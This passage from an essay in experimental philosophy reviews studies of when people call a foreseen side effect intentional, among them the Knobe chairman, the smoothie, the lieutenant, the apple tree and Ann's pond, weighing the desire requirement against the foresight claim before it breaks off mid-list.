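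Machery gave each of 126 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh one of the two stories. Of the 62 who read about the dollar, 95% said that Joe intentionally paid one dollar more. Of the 64 who read about the cup, 45% said that he intentionally obtained it. Most participants considered what Joe did neither blameworthy nor praiseworthy (90% for the dollar and 81% for the cup), and the two stories did not differ significantly on this question.

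The 95% figure is higher than any the harming chairman received, and few people want to pay more for a drink. This result would be strong evidence against the desire requirement if paying the dollar were a side effect. Phelan and Sarkissian (2009), in *Is the 'Trade-off Hypothesis' Worth Trading For?*, argue that it is not, because paying for something is a means of getting it. The usual test supports them, since Joe's plan would have failed if he had kept the dollar but would have worked just as well with an ordinary cup.

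Every dollar Joe pays, including the extra one, helps get him his smoothie, because the shop requires the whole price. This answers the objection that his means is paying the price, whatever it is, and that he merely puts up with its being a dollar higher than last time. If the payment is a means, the 95% does not count against the desire requirement, because Joe can want to hand over six dollars, say, for the sake of a drink, just as the dentist's patient can want an extraction for the sake of relief. Someone who believes that people require desire would have predicted a high figure for this story.

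Machery does not find the objection very plausible. He is struck that people give the same answer about a means the agent dislikes (paying the dollar) and a side effect readers dislike (harming the environment), and he thinks the simplest explanation is that they see both as costs. Phelan and Sarkissian reply that this explanation is no simpler. People presumably also call a means intentional when the agent likes it, and a pleasant means is not a cost. Whatever explains their answers about pleasant means probably explains their answers about unpleasant ones too, in which case costs are not needed to explain the extra-dollar story.

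The statistician Andrew Gelman (2011), in *The free cup and the extra dollar*, suggested two more stories that would help settle this. In one, the smoothie now costs a dollar *less*, so the change is not a cost to Joe, though he still pays. Gelman thought he would call paying the lower price intentional, because the price is central to buying a drink and the cup is incidental. In the other, the shop has stopped giving out the special cup, and Gelman thought he would not say that Joe intentionally obtained a regular one, although Joe misses out on something. Gelman ran no experiment, and his readers did not all share his intuitions. One would have given the opposite answer to both questions, and several would not even call paying the extra dollar intentional. The lower-price story is still a good test, and it would be cheap to run.

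The free cup case is a better test of the desire requirement, though it has received less attention. The cup really is a side effect, and Joe says he does not care about it. Yet 45% of people said he obtained it intentionally, nearly twice the 23% who said Knobe's chairman intentionally helped the environment. Perhaps some of them thought Joe was secretly pleased with the cup, but unless nearly all of them did, many people do not require desire for intentional action. The result counts equally against the foresight claim, because Joe knew about the cup when he ordered, and the other 55% said he did not obtain it intentionally.

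### Machery's cost hypothesis

Machery used these results to argue that the side-effect asymmetry has nothing to do with morality. His trade-off hypothesis is roughly that people who read about the harming chairman see the environmental damage as a cost, something bad he has to accept to get the greater benefit of the profits. They think people incur costs intentionally, so they conclude that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the program helps the environment, the side effect is not a cost because it is not bad, so readers don't have this reason to call it intentional.

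Machery's explanation resembles one that Knobe gave at the time. Knobe proposed that people call a foreseen side effect intentional if they consider it bad, morally or otherwise. Machery also requires the bad thing to be something the agent accepts in order to get a benefit. Knobe's explanation covers the smoothie cases too, since paying a dollar more is mildly bad and getting a free cup is mildly good, so Machery needed a case where the two explanations predict different answers.

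Machery tested Knobe's explanation with two stories about a runaway trolley. In the first, John can save five workmen by switching the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a sixth man. In the second, switching the trolley saves the five workmen and also a dog, which John says he does not care about. Most people said that what John did was appropriate (81% in the first story and 93% in the second), so Machery inferred that Knobe's explanation predicts the same answer about intentional action in both. But 56% said that John intentionally caused the man's death, while 23% said that he intentionally saved the dog.

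Phelan and Sarkissian point out that Knobe's explanation is about whether an outcome is good or bad, not whether causing it is appropriate. It can be appropriate to cause a man's death in order to save five others, but the death is still bad. Knobe's explanation therefore predicts the result as well as Machery's does. They also note that John says he doesn't care about the dog, while the other story doesn't mention how he feels about the man. Even if the trolley case did count against Knobe's explanation, it could not show what people say when nothing moral is at stake, because someone dies in it.

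#### A cost to whom?

A more basic problem is that Machery leaves open, in a footnote, whether readers must see the outcome as a cost or must think that the agent sees it as one. Phelan and Sarkissian argue that both options are problematic. If readers must think that the agent sees it as a cost, the harming chairman is a poor example, because he says that he does not care about the environment. If readers must see it as a cost, the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from Knobe's, because seeing something as a cost involves seeing it as bad.

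Phelan and Sarkissian had also found in earlier work that most people, when asked directly, did not consider the fall in New Jersey sales bad. So at least for that story, readers' own dislike of the outcome probably doesn't explain why they called it intentional, though the company's loss might.

Cova credits Ron Mallon with the point about whose cost it is. Cova also mentions a story of Knobe's that challenges the idea that readers must see the cost. A businessman in Nazi Germany makes changes that will increase his profits and also violate a law designed to identify people for the concentration camps. He does not care about violating it. In the study, 81% of people said that he violated the law intentionally, though hardly any reader can have regretted the violation. When the changes fulfilled the law instead, only 30% said that he fulfilled it intentionally.

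Another case Cova describes is a problem for the idea that the agent must see the cost. A terrorist plans to kill Americans by bombing a nightclub. He then learns that his son is inside and defuses the bomb, though he hates to do it. Saving the Americans is a cost he accepts because he wants more strongly to save his son. Most people said that he did not save the Americans intentionally.

Phelan and Sarkissian tested both versions of the hypothesis with Knobe's lieutenant, who sends a squad up a hill knowing that some of the soldiers will die. They gave 294 undergraduates one of four stories. In two of them, the lieutenant says that he cares about his soldiers more than anyone else, and in the others he says that he does not care at all what happens to them. The hill is either essential to the campaign or worthless, because his side cannot hold it. These are the shares who said that he intentionally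 caused the deaths:

| | Essential hill | Worthless hill |
|---|---|---|
| He cares about the soldiers | 45% | 71% |
| He does not care | 50% | 76% |

The caring lieutenant who needs the hill makes the clearest trade-off of the four, since he accepts a loss he hates for a benefit readers can recognise. On either version of the cost hypothesis, he should receive a high share of "intentionally" answers, but he received the lowest. If the answers depended on costs to the agent, more people should say "intentionally" when the lieutenant cares, but slightly fewer did, and the difference was not significant. If they depended on costs as the reader sees them, the essential hill should bring more "intentionally" answers than the worthless one, but it brought 26 points fewer.

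Phelan and Sarkissian think blame explains the pattern. Readers don't believe a lieutenant who says he cares about his men and then sacrifices them to take a useless hill. This explanation is plausible, but it limits what the experiment can show about costs. A good excuse might make people reluctant to say a death was caused intentionally without changing what they say about sales figures. Phelan and Sarkissian allow that costs may explain some cases.

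Machery had accepted that his hypothesis implied people should not call a bad side effect intentional unless they see it as a cost. In *Knobe versus Machery*, Mallon tested this with stories that readers could not plausibly understand as trade-offs, and again found the asymmetry between good and bad side effects. If Mallon is right that readers would not see trade-offs in these stories, people do not need to see a bad side effect as a cost to call it intentional.

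Evidence from people with Asperger syndrome raises a further doubt. In a blog post that Gelman quotes, Machery reported that he and Tiziana Zalla had found that people with the syndrome do not consider paying the extra dollar intentional. Yet according to Cova, they do show the usual asymmetry in the chairman stories. These results come from different studies, so the comparison is tentative. But if the same people call the harm intentional and the dollar not, they are unlikely to be treating both as costs and judging costs to be intentional.

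The cost hypothesis fails as a general theory, though it does better in morally neutral stories, where it correctly predicts the answers about New Jersey. Its failure doesn't support the desire requirement, because Machery's critics dispute his explanation of the answers, not the answers themselves. A cost is something the agent or the reader would rather avoid. If the agent would rather avoid the fall in sales and people still say he brought it about intentionally, they are not requiring him to desire it.

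### Breaking a convention

A broken norm can make people more willing to say that someone brought about a side effect intentionally, even when the story mentions no cost. In *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, Uttich and Lombrozo describe a company that makes invented products called Gizmos. The vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but turn the company's Gizmos black. In one version, the industry convention is to make Gizmos darker than blue, so black ones comply with it. In the other, the convention is to make them lighter than blue, so black ones violate it. The chairman knows the convention and says that he does not care at all about the colour. He starts the program, and the Gizmos come out black.

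The outcome and the chairman's words are the same in both versions; only the convention differs. Participants rated how appropriate it was to say that the chairman intentionally made Gizmos darker than blue, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

Uttich and Lombrozo tested this design with 300 Berkeley undergraduates and 12 stories about a company's chairman, a doctor or a trucking company. About half the stories involved a convention and about half a moral norm. In one of the moral stories, a program has a 25% chance of harming the environment. The industry standard allows a risk of up to 45% in one version and up to 5% in the other, and the environment suffers harm in both.

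People found it more appropriate to say "intentionally" when the agent broke the norm. This effect did not differ significantly between conventions and moral norms (p = 0.13). But with 25 people per story, the experiment might well have missed a moderate difference, so it does not show that breaking a colour convention has as large an effect as breaking an environmental standard.

Uttich and Lombrozo consider the objection that readers know nothing about Gizmos and may infer from a convention that black ones are bad. One could add that black Gizmos might be harder to sell in an industry that prefers pale ones, which would make breaking the convention costly. Uttich and Lombrozo answered the first objection with a second experiment, using outcomes about which people already had strong moral views. They conclude that the asymmetry depends on whether the agent broke a norm. The Nazi law fits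 this conclusion rather well, since most readers must have thought that breaking it was good.

Costs do not explain the Gizmos case, at least as the story describes it, but norms cannot be the whole explanation either. Cova notes that no norm forbids a company to let its sales fall in one state, and people still called the fall in New Jersey intentional.

The Gizmo result does not count directly against the desire requirement. On Uttich and Lombrozo's account of norm-breaking, people may say "intentionally" more often because they see more desire. But someone who breaks a convention for money shows only that he wants the money more than he wants to follow the convention. Readers can learn that about the Gizmo chairman without concluding that he likes black.

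### The apple tree

Asking readers directly, as Sripada did, is the best way to find out whether they attribute a desire to the agent. In *On Doing Things Intentionally*, Cova, Dupoux and Jacob (2012) did this with a story that has no villain and no human victim.

A company plans to expand its building, which will increase profits but requires cutting down an apple tree in front of the chairman's office. The chairman has always hated this tree and has often said so. When the vice-president brings him the plans and mentions the tree, the chairman replies that it has annoyed him ever since he moved into the office, but that he does not care at all whether it is cut down and cares only about making profits. The company starts the expansion and removes the tree.

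Cova and colleagues gave the story to 34 people and asked whether the chairman intentionally had the tree cut down, on a scale from −3 ("no") to 3 ("yes"). They also asked how much he wanted it cut down, from −3 ("he didn't want to") to 3 ("he really wanted to"), with 0 meaning that he didn't care. Answers about wanting averaged 0.90, with 57% above 0, while answers about intentional action averaged −0.62, with 29% above 0.

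Defenders of the desire requirement have long said that readers do not simply take an agent at his word, and the answers about wanting support this claim. The chairman says that he does not care, but more than half of the readers rated him above the point on the scale for not caring. They had a good reason to doubt him, as he had been complaining about the tree for years.

But Cova and colleagues write that most people judged both that the chairman wanted the outcome and that he did not bring it about intentionally. Two separate percentages cannot establish that most people held both views. If 57% thought he wanted the tree gone and only 29% called its removal intentional, at least 28%, or only about ten people, must have thought he wanted it gone without calling its removal intentional. Some of them may have answered 0 rather than denying that it was intentional. All of them read a story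 in which the chairman knew what would happen and chose to go ahead, so desire and foresight together were not enough for these readers to call the removal intentional.

These answers are consistent with the desire requirement, which is only a necessary condition. They are also compatible with Malle and Knobe's model, in which an intentional action requires an intention that results from the desire. The chairman wants to be rid of the tree, but he doesn't act on that desire. He approves the plans for profit, and would have approved them even if he had loved the tree.

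The other version of the story is the one that threatens the desire requirement. Here the chairman has a long relationship with the tree. In a footnote, Cova and colleagues describe results that they credit to Cova and Hichem Naar. People tended to say that the chairman did not desire to have the tree cut down, and they also tended to say that he had it cut down intentionally. If a majority gave each answer, some people must have given both, calling the outcome intentional while seeing no desire for it. Blame does not easily explain their answers, since cutting down one's own company's apple tree is not seriously wrong, and the chairman who hates the tree does the same thing.

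Across the two versions, people saw more desire in the chairman who hated the tree but were *less* willing to say that he had it cut down intentionally, which the desire requirement would not lead us to expect. In Sripada's harm stories, people leaned towards "intentionally" but were unsure about the desire. It is hard to believe that sensing a slight wish for the harm led them to that answer, when a more obvious wish has so little effect in the case of the tree.

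A defender of the desire requirement has one good reply, that the company needs to cut down the tree to expand, so removing it looks more like a step in the construction than a side effect. By the usual test, the removal is a means, because the plan would not have worked with the tree still standing. The chairman who is attached to the tree might then want it removed in the same way that Joe wants to hand over his money. People who said he did not desire its removal may have meant only that he took no pleasure in it.

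This reply creates a new difficulty, though. If the removal is a means, then the chairman who hates the tree wants it gone twice over, once for the sake of the building and once for its own sake. By the defender's reasoning nearly everyone should say that he had it cut down intentionally, and 29% did. So the reply protects the desire requirement from one version of the story only by making the other one very hard to understand. (A new story in which the tree dies from the builders' dust, say, would avoid the problem.)

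The pair also appears to conflict with *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, where Guglielmo and Malle found that judgments of intentionality rise with the agent's desire, including for nonmoral actions. Both findings could be right if people respond to the agent's attitude in more than one way. An agent's reluctance seems to make people more willing to call the loss of a tree intentional, whereas regret over a bad outcome for other people makes them less willing. In *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, Quillien and German argue that people judge intentionality by how far the outcome depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen.

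### With costs and norms removed

Most people tend to say that an agent brought about an outcome intentionally when it is a loss to the agent, as with the New Jersey sales and the beloved tree, and most say the agent did not when it is a gain, as with rising sales and the hated tree. Few stories have an outcome that breaks no norm and leaves the agent neither better nor worse off, and people disagree about the ones that come close.

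Greg's plastic bag, which divided people so widely, is a morally neutral side effect. Joe's cup is nearly as neutral, since a souvenir he does not care about is hardly a gain, and people split 45 to 55. Thomas Nadelhoffer asked people about a sniper who heats his rifle's barrel as a side effect of firing it, and 68% said that he heated the barrel intentionally. A warm barrel is about as neutral as an outcome can be, but people's moral views of the shooting may have affected their answers.

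In the two stories with percentages, between a third and two thirds of people give each answer. If people required desire, nearly everyone should answer "no" in all three stories, because none of the agents has an obvious reason to want the outcome. If foresight and choice were enough, nearly everyone should answer "yes", at least about Joe, who hears about the cup before he orders. Some readers may have imagined a desire that the story never mentions, but a sniper seems unlikely to want a warm barrel.

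## Whether foresight alone is enough

Joe's souvenir cup counts against the foresight claim, but the cup is so trivial that readers may have thought it played no part in his decision. A tougher test would use an important outcome that the agent clearly foresees, and vary only how the agent feels about it. If foresight and choice are enough, those feelings should not affect whether readers call the outcome intentional.

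### Agents who know and are sorry

The story of Ann, who fills in her pond although she is sorry to sadden the children who play there, comes close to a case of foresight alone. In the original version, which Mele (2007) wrote with Fiery Cushman, she says, "I know that I'll make those kids sad". According to Cova and colleagues, people's answers about whether she made the children sad intentionally averaged 3.19 on a scale from 1 ("no") to 7 ("yes"), and only 28% said yes.

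One might object that a few sad children are hardly a bad outcome, so Cova and colleagues cite two stories in which the outcome is clearly bad. In City Planner, by Phelan and Sarkissian, a planner starts a programme that will clean up toxic waste in a former industrial area but also increase joblessness, and 29% of people said he increased joblessness intentionally. In Lever, by Alessandro Lanteri, diverting a trolley saves five people and kills a sixth as a side effect, and 29% again called the killing intentional.

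Experimenters took care to keep blame out of their stories, but bad outcomes are still useful for testing the foresight claim because people are usually more willing to say "intentionally" when a side effect is bad. If most people still say "no" about a death that the agent foresaw, the claim has failed where it was most likely to succeed.

A defender can object that "Ann intentionally made the children sad" sounds like an accusation, and that readers want to spare a woman who has done nothing wrong. Similarly, readers may not want to compliment the helping chairman. The objection is reasonable for each story on its own, but it does not explain one of Thomas Nadelhoffer's experiments from 2006, where readers have no accusation or compliment to avoid. A hunter shoots a deer, knowing that the noise will make an eagle fly away, and does not care about the eagle. Hindriks reports in *Normativity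 in Action* that only 35% of people said the hunter intentionally caused the eagle to fly away.

Hindriks concludes that people do not call an effect intentional when the agent is indifferent to it and it has no moral significance. That is too sweeping, since most people did call the fall in New Jersey sales and the heating of the sniper's rifle barrel intentional. But people answered differently about the eagle and the barrel, which is a problem for the claim that foresight is enough. Both cases involve a side effect of firing a rifle, so if foresight were enough, nearly everybody should have said "yes" to both.

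A single story cannot show that the agent's attitude makes the difference, so Cova compared several versions of Ann's story in *Unconsidered intentional actions*. He gave 30 people the original story and another 30 a version in which she says "So what?" and asks why she should bother about the children's feelings. The average intentionality rating was 2.77 for the original, regretful Ann and 4.17 for the indifferent one. Readers also rated the regretful Ann as sorrier (5.60 versus 2.41). Across the two groups, the sorrier people thought she was, the less intentional they rated her action (a correlation of −0.51).

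In a third version, Ann calls the children little brats and says that their sadness is all the more reason to fill in the pond. Another 30 people gave this Ann, who desires the outcome, an average rating of 4.43, barely higher than the indifferent Ann's. If people required a desire, the big rise in ratings should come when Ann starts to want the children to be sad, but it comes earlier, when she stops being sorry.

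These figures call for some caution. In the unkind versions the children will be "very sad", rather than just "sad" as in the original, so the outcome is slightly worse. Cova also writes that most readers of the indifferent version judged that Ann made the children sad intentionally, but an average of 4.17, with a standard deviation above two points, doesn't show that most did. Readers were divided about both the indifferent Ann and the spiteful one.

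Cova also asked whether Ann took the children's sadness into consideration. People thought the regretful Ann did so more than the indifferent one (5.59 against 3.90), but they judged her effect on the children less intentional. This fits poorly with the condition Bratman considered adding to foresight, that the agent is aware of bringing about the result and is not indifferent to it, since the regretful Ann meets that condition. The condition may still suit a loss that falls on the agent, such as a ruined heirloom, but it does not suit a harm to other people.

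Other stories show the same effect of regret. Feltz's overview, *The Knobe Effect*, describes a study by Steven Sverdlik about a man named Jones who has to mow his lawn early in the morning and foresees that he will wake his neighbours. People judged this less intentional when the story said that he regretted it than when it did not mention regret. And in the study by Guglielmo and Malle, according to Hindriks, 87% of people said that the indifferent chairman harmed the environment intentionally, compared with 40% for one who found the harm unfortunate. (That 40% is bad news for the desire requirement as well, since it is hard to see a desire in somebody who calls the outcome unfortunate.)

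### When the agent's words make no difference

Not every experiment finds that attitude matters. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd found that when a side effect is harmful, the attitude the agent expresses does not significantly affect whether people call it intentional. Their answers depend instead on how bad the side effect or the agent's main goal is. When a side effect is helpful, he found that people's answers depend on the agent's attitude but not on how good the goal or the side effect is.

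The lieutenant stories also seem to conflict with Ann's, because people's answers hardly changed when the lieutenant said he cared about his men. Phelan and Sarkissian think readers disbelieve the caring lieutenant when the hill is worthless, and suggest that readers also doubt that the lieutenant is really callous when he needs the hill. Looking after soldiers is part of his job, and he has a pressing military reason to take the hill, so he may care more than he says.

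If that is right, what an agent says affects readers' judgments only when the rest of the story makes it believable. Ann's regret is easy to believe because she gives a sensible reason for filling in the pond and has no obvious motive to lie. Shepherd's finding would then mean that readers are reluctant to believe what agents say about a harm, which is plausible, since people who do harm often say they are sorry.

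But this explanation is rather flexible, since it assumes that readers disbelieve the kind lieutenant in one story and the unkind one in another. Phelan and Sarkissian offer it as a hypothesis. Researchers could easily test it by asking readers how much the lieutenant cares about his men, as Cova asked how sorry Ann was.

There is better evidence that the agent's reason for acting makes a difference even when he says the same thing about the side effect. Cova and colleagues gave each of 119 students one of four stories in which a chairman says he doesn't care about the environment. In two of the stories he says he only wants to make money, and in the other two he says he only wants to save his employees' jobs. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average intentionality rating for harming the environment was 3.87 when he acted for money and 2.00 when he acted for the jobs. For helping the environment,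 the averages were −3.03 and −3.36, which did not differ significantly.

Cova and colleagues predicted that the goal would matter only when the side effect was bad. The results were in that direction, but the goal did not matter significantly more for harm than for help (p = 0.14). And 2.00 is still well on the "yes" side, so a good reason made the harm seem less intentional, but not unintentional.

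Whether a reason is good enough depends partly on the reader. In a study by Tannenbaum, Ditto and Pizarro, people read about a military attack in Iraq by either American forces or Iraqi insurgents. Both sides knew that civilians might die, tried to limit the deaths and said afterwards that the risk had been necessary. Conservatives judged the deaths of American civilians more intentional than those of Iraqi civilians, and the difference was larger among the more conservative. Liberals judged the two about equally intentional. Cova and colleagues think this is because conservatives approved of the American goal but not the insurgents'. Another possible explanation is that conservatives valued Iraqi lives less. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because both the attackers and the victims differed between the stories.

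The lieutenant knows that some of his men will be killed. Yet when he needs the hill, about half of readers deny that he caused the deaths intentionally, whether or not he says that he cares. This is evidence against the claim that foresight alone is enough, and it hardly matters for that claim whether readers respond to the agent's attitude, to his reasons, or to one as a sign of the other.

### Certain outcomes and possible ones

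Foresight can mean believing that an action *will* bring about an outcome or only that it *may*. Drivers know that any trip may end in a collision, but that knowledge does not make their crashes intentional. Defenders of the foresight claim should therefore restrict it to outcomes that the agent is sure of.

The restriction does not help with Ann's case, because she is sure that the children will be sad. But it raises the question of how much foresight an agent must have for people to call an outcome intentional in cases where they are inclined to, such as the indifferent chairman's.

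An agent may need very little foresight for people to call a harm intentional. Cova and colleagues gave 20 people a version of the harm story in which the program has only a 10% chance of harming the environment. The harm occurs, and most of the 20 said that the chairman caused it intentionally. The sample is tiny, though, and "most" could mean as few as 11 people.

Nadelhoffer's results suggest the opposite. In another set of his 2006 stories, a hunter kills a deer to win a competition and, as a side effect, also kills a bird-watcher. The four versions differ in how likely the hunter thinks he is to kill the bird-watcher. The less likely he thinks it is, the less intentional people considered the killing.

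Cova and colleagues offer two explanations for this. People find it easier to believe that someone did not want a bad outcome if he thought it unlikely, so a low probability may make the hunter seem more reluctant. Or people may treat the hunter's estimate as evidence of the actual probability. The first explanation would also account for the 10% case, because people will not assume that a chairman is reluctant once he has said he does not care.

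Another pair of Nadelhoffer's stories makes explanations of this kind harder to accept. In one, a thief drives off with stolen goods while a police officer clings to the car. The thief swerves to shake him off, knowing this puts the officer in grave danger but not caring, because he just wants to get away. The officer falls into oncoming traffic and dies. Only 37% of people said the thief brought about the death intentionally. In the other story, a panicking driver shakes off an armed carjacker in the same way, also without caring about the danger, and 10% said he brought about the death intentionally.

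Feltz's overview also reports that, on a scale from 1 to 6, people's blame ratings averaged 5.11 for the thief and 2.01 for the driver escaping the carjacker. The thief was indifferent and knew the risk, somebody died, and readers blamed him heavily, but nearly two thirds of them still did not call the death intentional. Perhaps this is because he knew only that the officer was in danger, while Knobe's chairman knew that the program would harm the environment. The stories also differ in other ways, such as the thief having only seconds to decide, but the results for the thief make it unwise to draw strong conclusions from the 20 people who read about a 10% chance.

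#### Long shots that the agent wants

Belief matters much less when the agent is trying to bring the outcome about. Mele and Cushman wrote a story about Earl, a powerful bowler whose friends tell him that the pins are made of metal and weigh 200 pounds each. They offer him ten dollars to knock the pins over. Earl thinks his chance is very slim but wants very much to succeed, so he bowls as hard as he can. The pins are actually ordinary wooden ones, and he knocks them all down. People gave an average of 6.36 out of 7 when asked whether he knocked them down intentionally.

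In their paper's third study, Quillien and German checked that readers of such stories do think the agent's belief is weak. They used Earl's story and two new ones. In one, a disgruntled power-plant worker presses the button to shut down the reactor, though he knows he lacks the security key it requires. In the other, a gunman realises at the last moment that he forgot to load his rifle and fires at his victim anyway. Both succeed, because a safety feature was off and some bullets were left in the rifle.

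Quillien and German recruited 90 people and analysed the answers of the 66 who passed their attention and comprehension checks. On a scale from 1 to 7, answers averaged only 2.24 when people were asked whether the agent believed that he would bring about the outcome, but 4.64 when they were asked whether he did so intentionally. Answers to the second question varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.30, and each story had only about 22 readers. Still, many people evidently do not require an agent to expect success in order to call the outcome intentional.

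All three agents wanted the outcome, so the study cannot show whether foresight is enough without desire. It tests instead whether someone who has the desire also needs a confident belief. Quillien and German argue that he needs only to think his action makes the outcome a little more likely. If he thought it made no difference, his desire for the outcome could not be what led him to act. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man presses hard on the page to make ten legible carbon copies, but is not at all confident that he is succeeding. If he is in fact making them, he is doing it intentionally.

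One of Nadelhoffer's earlier experiments tests an extreme case. Fred has to enter a ten-digit code he doesn't know to stop a nuclear reactor from exploding. He types the first ten digits that come into his head, which have a one in ten billion chance of being right, and they are correct. 73% of people said that he intentionally prevented the explosion. In another version, a vengeful Fred guesses the code that *causes* a meltdown, and 83% said that he caused it intentionally.

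People are sometimes less willing to call an outcome intentional when it depends on luck. In one of Knobe's experiments, Jake is trying to win a rifle contest. When he is an expert marksman, 79% of people said that he hit the bull's-eye intentionally, but 28% said so when he is a poor shot whose hand slips. The unskilled Jake knows that he may hit the target, wants to hit it and chooses to shoot, yet most people did not call his hit intentional. When Jake instead shoots at his aunt for her money, 95% said that he killed her intentionally if he is an expert, and 76% said so if he is a poor shot whose hand slips. People seem much less concerned with luck when lives are at stake.

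The agent usually has to have *some* idea that the outcome is possible, as the low ratings for Ezra and the burglar suggest. There may be exceptions. In some stories, many readers who think the agent neither believed he would do something nor desired to do it still call the action intentional, although a good number of these answers look like bias.

### Cushman and Mele's sixteen stories

Figures such as 28% and 40% may arise because people are unsure, or because different people apply different rules with some confidence. An experimenter has to see how the same person answers many stories to find out which. Cushman and Mele did this in a 2008 study, which Feltz's overview describes.

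Each participant read 16 stories, including the two chairman stories, some stories in which the agent had a belief about the outcome but no desire for it, and some in which the agent had the desire but not the belief. The side effect was morally neutral or good in 13 of the 16. Some participants said the chairman brought about the side effect intentionally in both the harm and help stories, some said he did so in neither, and some said he did so only in the harm story.

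From the answers across all 16 stories, Cushman and Mele concluded that

- everyone treats desire as sufficient for an intentional action,
- only about 20% of people treat foresight as sufficient in general, and
- most people treat foresight as sufficient when the action is bad.

Cushman and Mele describe "two-and-a-half" folk concepts of intentional action. One is based on belief and another on desire. The "half" is people's special treatment of bad actions, which might reflect a third concept or just a bias.

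Cushman and Mele's evidence for the half concept came partly from the order of the stories. Half of the participants read about the harming chairman among the first four stories, and they rated the harm as much more intentional than the other half, who read about him among the last five. Cushman and Mele think that reading many stories with neutral and good side effects inclines people to the view that belief is not enough, which they then apply to the harm. They also found that people who said "no" to both chairmen answered the non-moral stories in the same way as people who said "yes" only to the harm. The two groups seem to share a rule based on desire and to differ only about bad actions.

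Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler point out in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* that the order effect did not remove the asymmetry between harm and help. But it does make the special rule for bad actions look fragile. Someone with a settled concept on which foreseeing a harm is enough should not give it up after reading a dozen stories about harmless things. If the later answers are more considered, the early ones look more like a bias. But the later answers may not be more considered, since people who have just said "no" many times may simply keep saying it.

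#### How well the three conclusions hold up

The 20% figure fits the helping chairman quite well. Anyone who thinks that foresight is always enough has to say that he helped the environment intentionally, so the share who say this is roughly the maximum share who hold that view. It was 23% in Knobe's original experiment and only 7.5% in the German survey. Some people may avoid saying he helped intentionally because it sounds like undeserved praise, which would make the true share higher.

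The neutral stories fit less well. If four fifths of people require a desire except when the action is bad, only about a fifth should call a neutral side effect intentional when the agent does not want it. The actual shares were 35% for the eagle, 45% for the cup, 68% for the rifle barrel and 75% for Susan's New Jersey sales. Some readers may have imagined that the agent had a desire, but many would have had to do so to explain a gap of that size.

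Cova and colleagues object that Ann, City Planner and Lever are counterexamples to the claim about bad actions. In each case the agent foresaw a bad effect (sad children, more joblessness and a man's death, respectively), but more than 70% of people did not call it intentional. Ann is an especially awkward case because she is Mele and Cushman's own character. The rule needs an exception for agents who are reluctant or have a good reason, and with that exception it is no longer about foresight alone. It is also hard to say how often the exception applies, since Machery's trolley story has the same structure as Lever and 56% of its readers called the death intentional.

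That leaves desire as a sufficient condition, which has some support. Cova and colleagues wrote a story in which a chairman can choose between two equally profitable programs, one of which also helps the environment. Nobody will be able to prove that the company was responsible for the help, so it will do nothing for his reputation. He chooses that program. Of the 25 people who read the story, 20 considered the help a side effect, and 16 of those 20 said that he helped the environment intentionally. (One can doubt whether it is a side effect at all. The help is the only thing that distinguishes the two programs, so it must be why he chose as he did.)

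But desire alone can't be sufficient. The clumsy Jake at the rifle contest is a counterexample, and so is Jen, another of Mele and Cushman's characters, who loses control of her car on the way to buy weed spray and crushes the weeds. She wanted to be rid of them, but most people said she did not eliminate them intentionally. One could reply that Jen did not crush the weeds by acting on her desire. That reply works for her and for the chairman who hates his apple tree, but not for Jake, who fires because he wants to hit the target.

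### The foresight claim that survives

The foresight claim is false as a general claim about ordinary speakers, even when the agent is certain of the outcome, but a narrower version holds for harms to other people. Most people will call such a harm intentional if the agent expects it and goes ahead without visible reluctance or a good enough reason. They don't need to see a desire for the harm, as the small difference between responses to the indifferent Ann and the spiteful Ann suggests. The chairman is a much better example of what most people say, though, because readers were too divided about the indifferent Ann.

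"Expects" has to stay in that formula for now, because the case for weakening it to "thinks possible" rests on responses from 20 people, and the thief and hunter cases both count against it. The original foresight claim may be true of a minority who call any foreseen result of a choice intentional, good or bad. Judging by responses to the helping chairman case, they are probably no more than about a quarter of the population, and perhaps less than a tenth.

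## Whether "intentionally" has more than one meaning

Readers of the same story about a souvenir cup or a warm rifle barrel give opposite answers, which counts against both the desire requirement and the foresight claim. The disagreement would be less surprising if "intentionally" were ambiguous. Two people who agree on the facts about a village can give different answers about whether it has a bank if one is thinking of money and the other of the river. Perhaps the desire requirement is true of one sense of "intentionally" and the foresight claim of another.

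### Motive and foreknowledge

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski proposed in 2007 that "intentionally" has two meanings, a view they called "interpretive diversity". Doing something intentionally can mean having a motive for it or knowing beforehand that one will bring it about, and the same person can use either meaning, depending on the context. They suggest that most people who read about the harming chairman have foreknowledge in mind and say "yes" because he knew about the harm. Most people who read about the helping chairman have motive in mind and say "no" because he had no motive to help.

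Nichols and Ulatowski gave the same people both chairman stories and asked them to explain their answers. According to Feltz's overview *The Knobe Effect*, roughly a third called both side effects intentional, a third called neither intentional, and a third called only the harm intentional. Those who answered "intentional" said the chairman knew what would happen, and those who answered "not intentional" said he did not desire it.

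These explanations help show whether the people who called the harm intentional also thought the chairman desired it, which Sripada's averages left open. When asked for their reasons, they mentioned what the chairman knew. A defender of the desire requirement can reply that people are poor judges of their own reasons, and that someone who mentions only knowledge may also have sensed a desire. But this is hard to believe of the third who also called the *help* intentional, because Sripada's readers were fairly sure that the helping chairman had no desire to help. The desire requirement looks false for that third.

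They may make up less than a third of the population, though. Far fewer people call the help intentional when they read only that story, so reading both stories may lead some people to give the same answer to each.

Cushman and Mele point out that the chairman foresees the side effect but doesn't desire it in both stories. People's answers can therefore show that some treat foresight as sufficient and others treat desire as necessary, but not that there is one concept based on belief and another based on desire. This limitation matters little for the desire requirement, which is only about what is necessary.

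A more damaging objection, from Cova and colleagues, is that Nichols and Ulatowski never say what makes a reader choose one meaning over the other. Without that explanation, the theory can accommodate any answer about an agent who has foresight but no motive, because its defenders can attribute a "yes" to the foreknowledge meaning and a "no" to the motive meaning.

They also argue that no rule could save the theory, because people sometimes say "no" when both readings should lead them to say "yes". Two of their examples are the chairman who hates his apple tree and clumsy Jake at the rifle contest. Jake's case is weaker because it works only if being aware of a slim chance counts as foreknowledge, and there is little evidence that it does.

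### Three meanings and what selects them

When Cova and colleagues ran pilot studies with groups of friends, people would compare their answers afterwards and start arguing about what "intentionally" really means. Some insisted that it takes an intention, and others denied it. Cova and colleagues concluded that the word has three meanings:

- **Desire.** The agent wanted the outcome at least as much as we expected.
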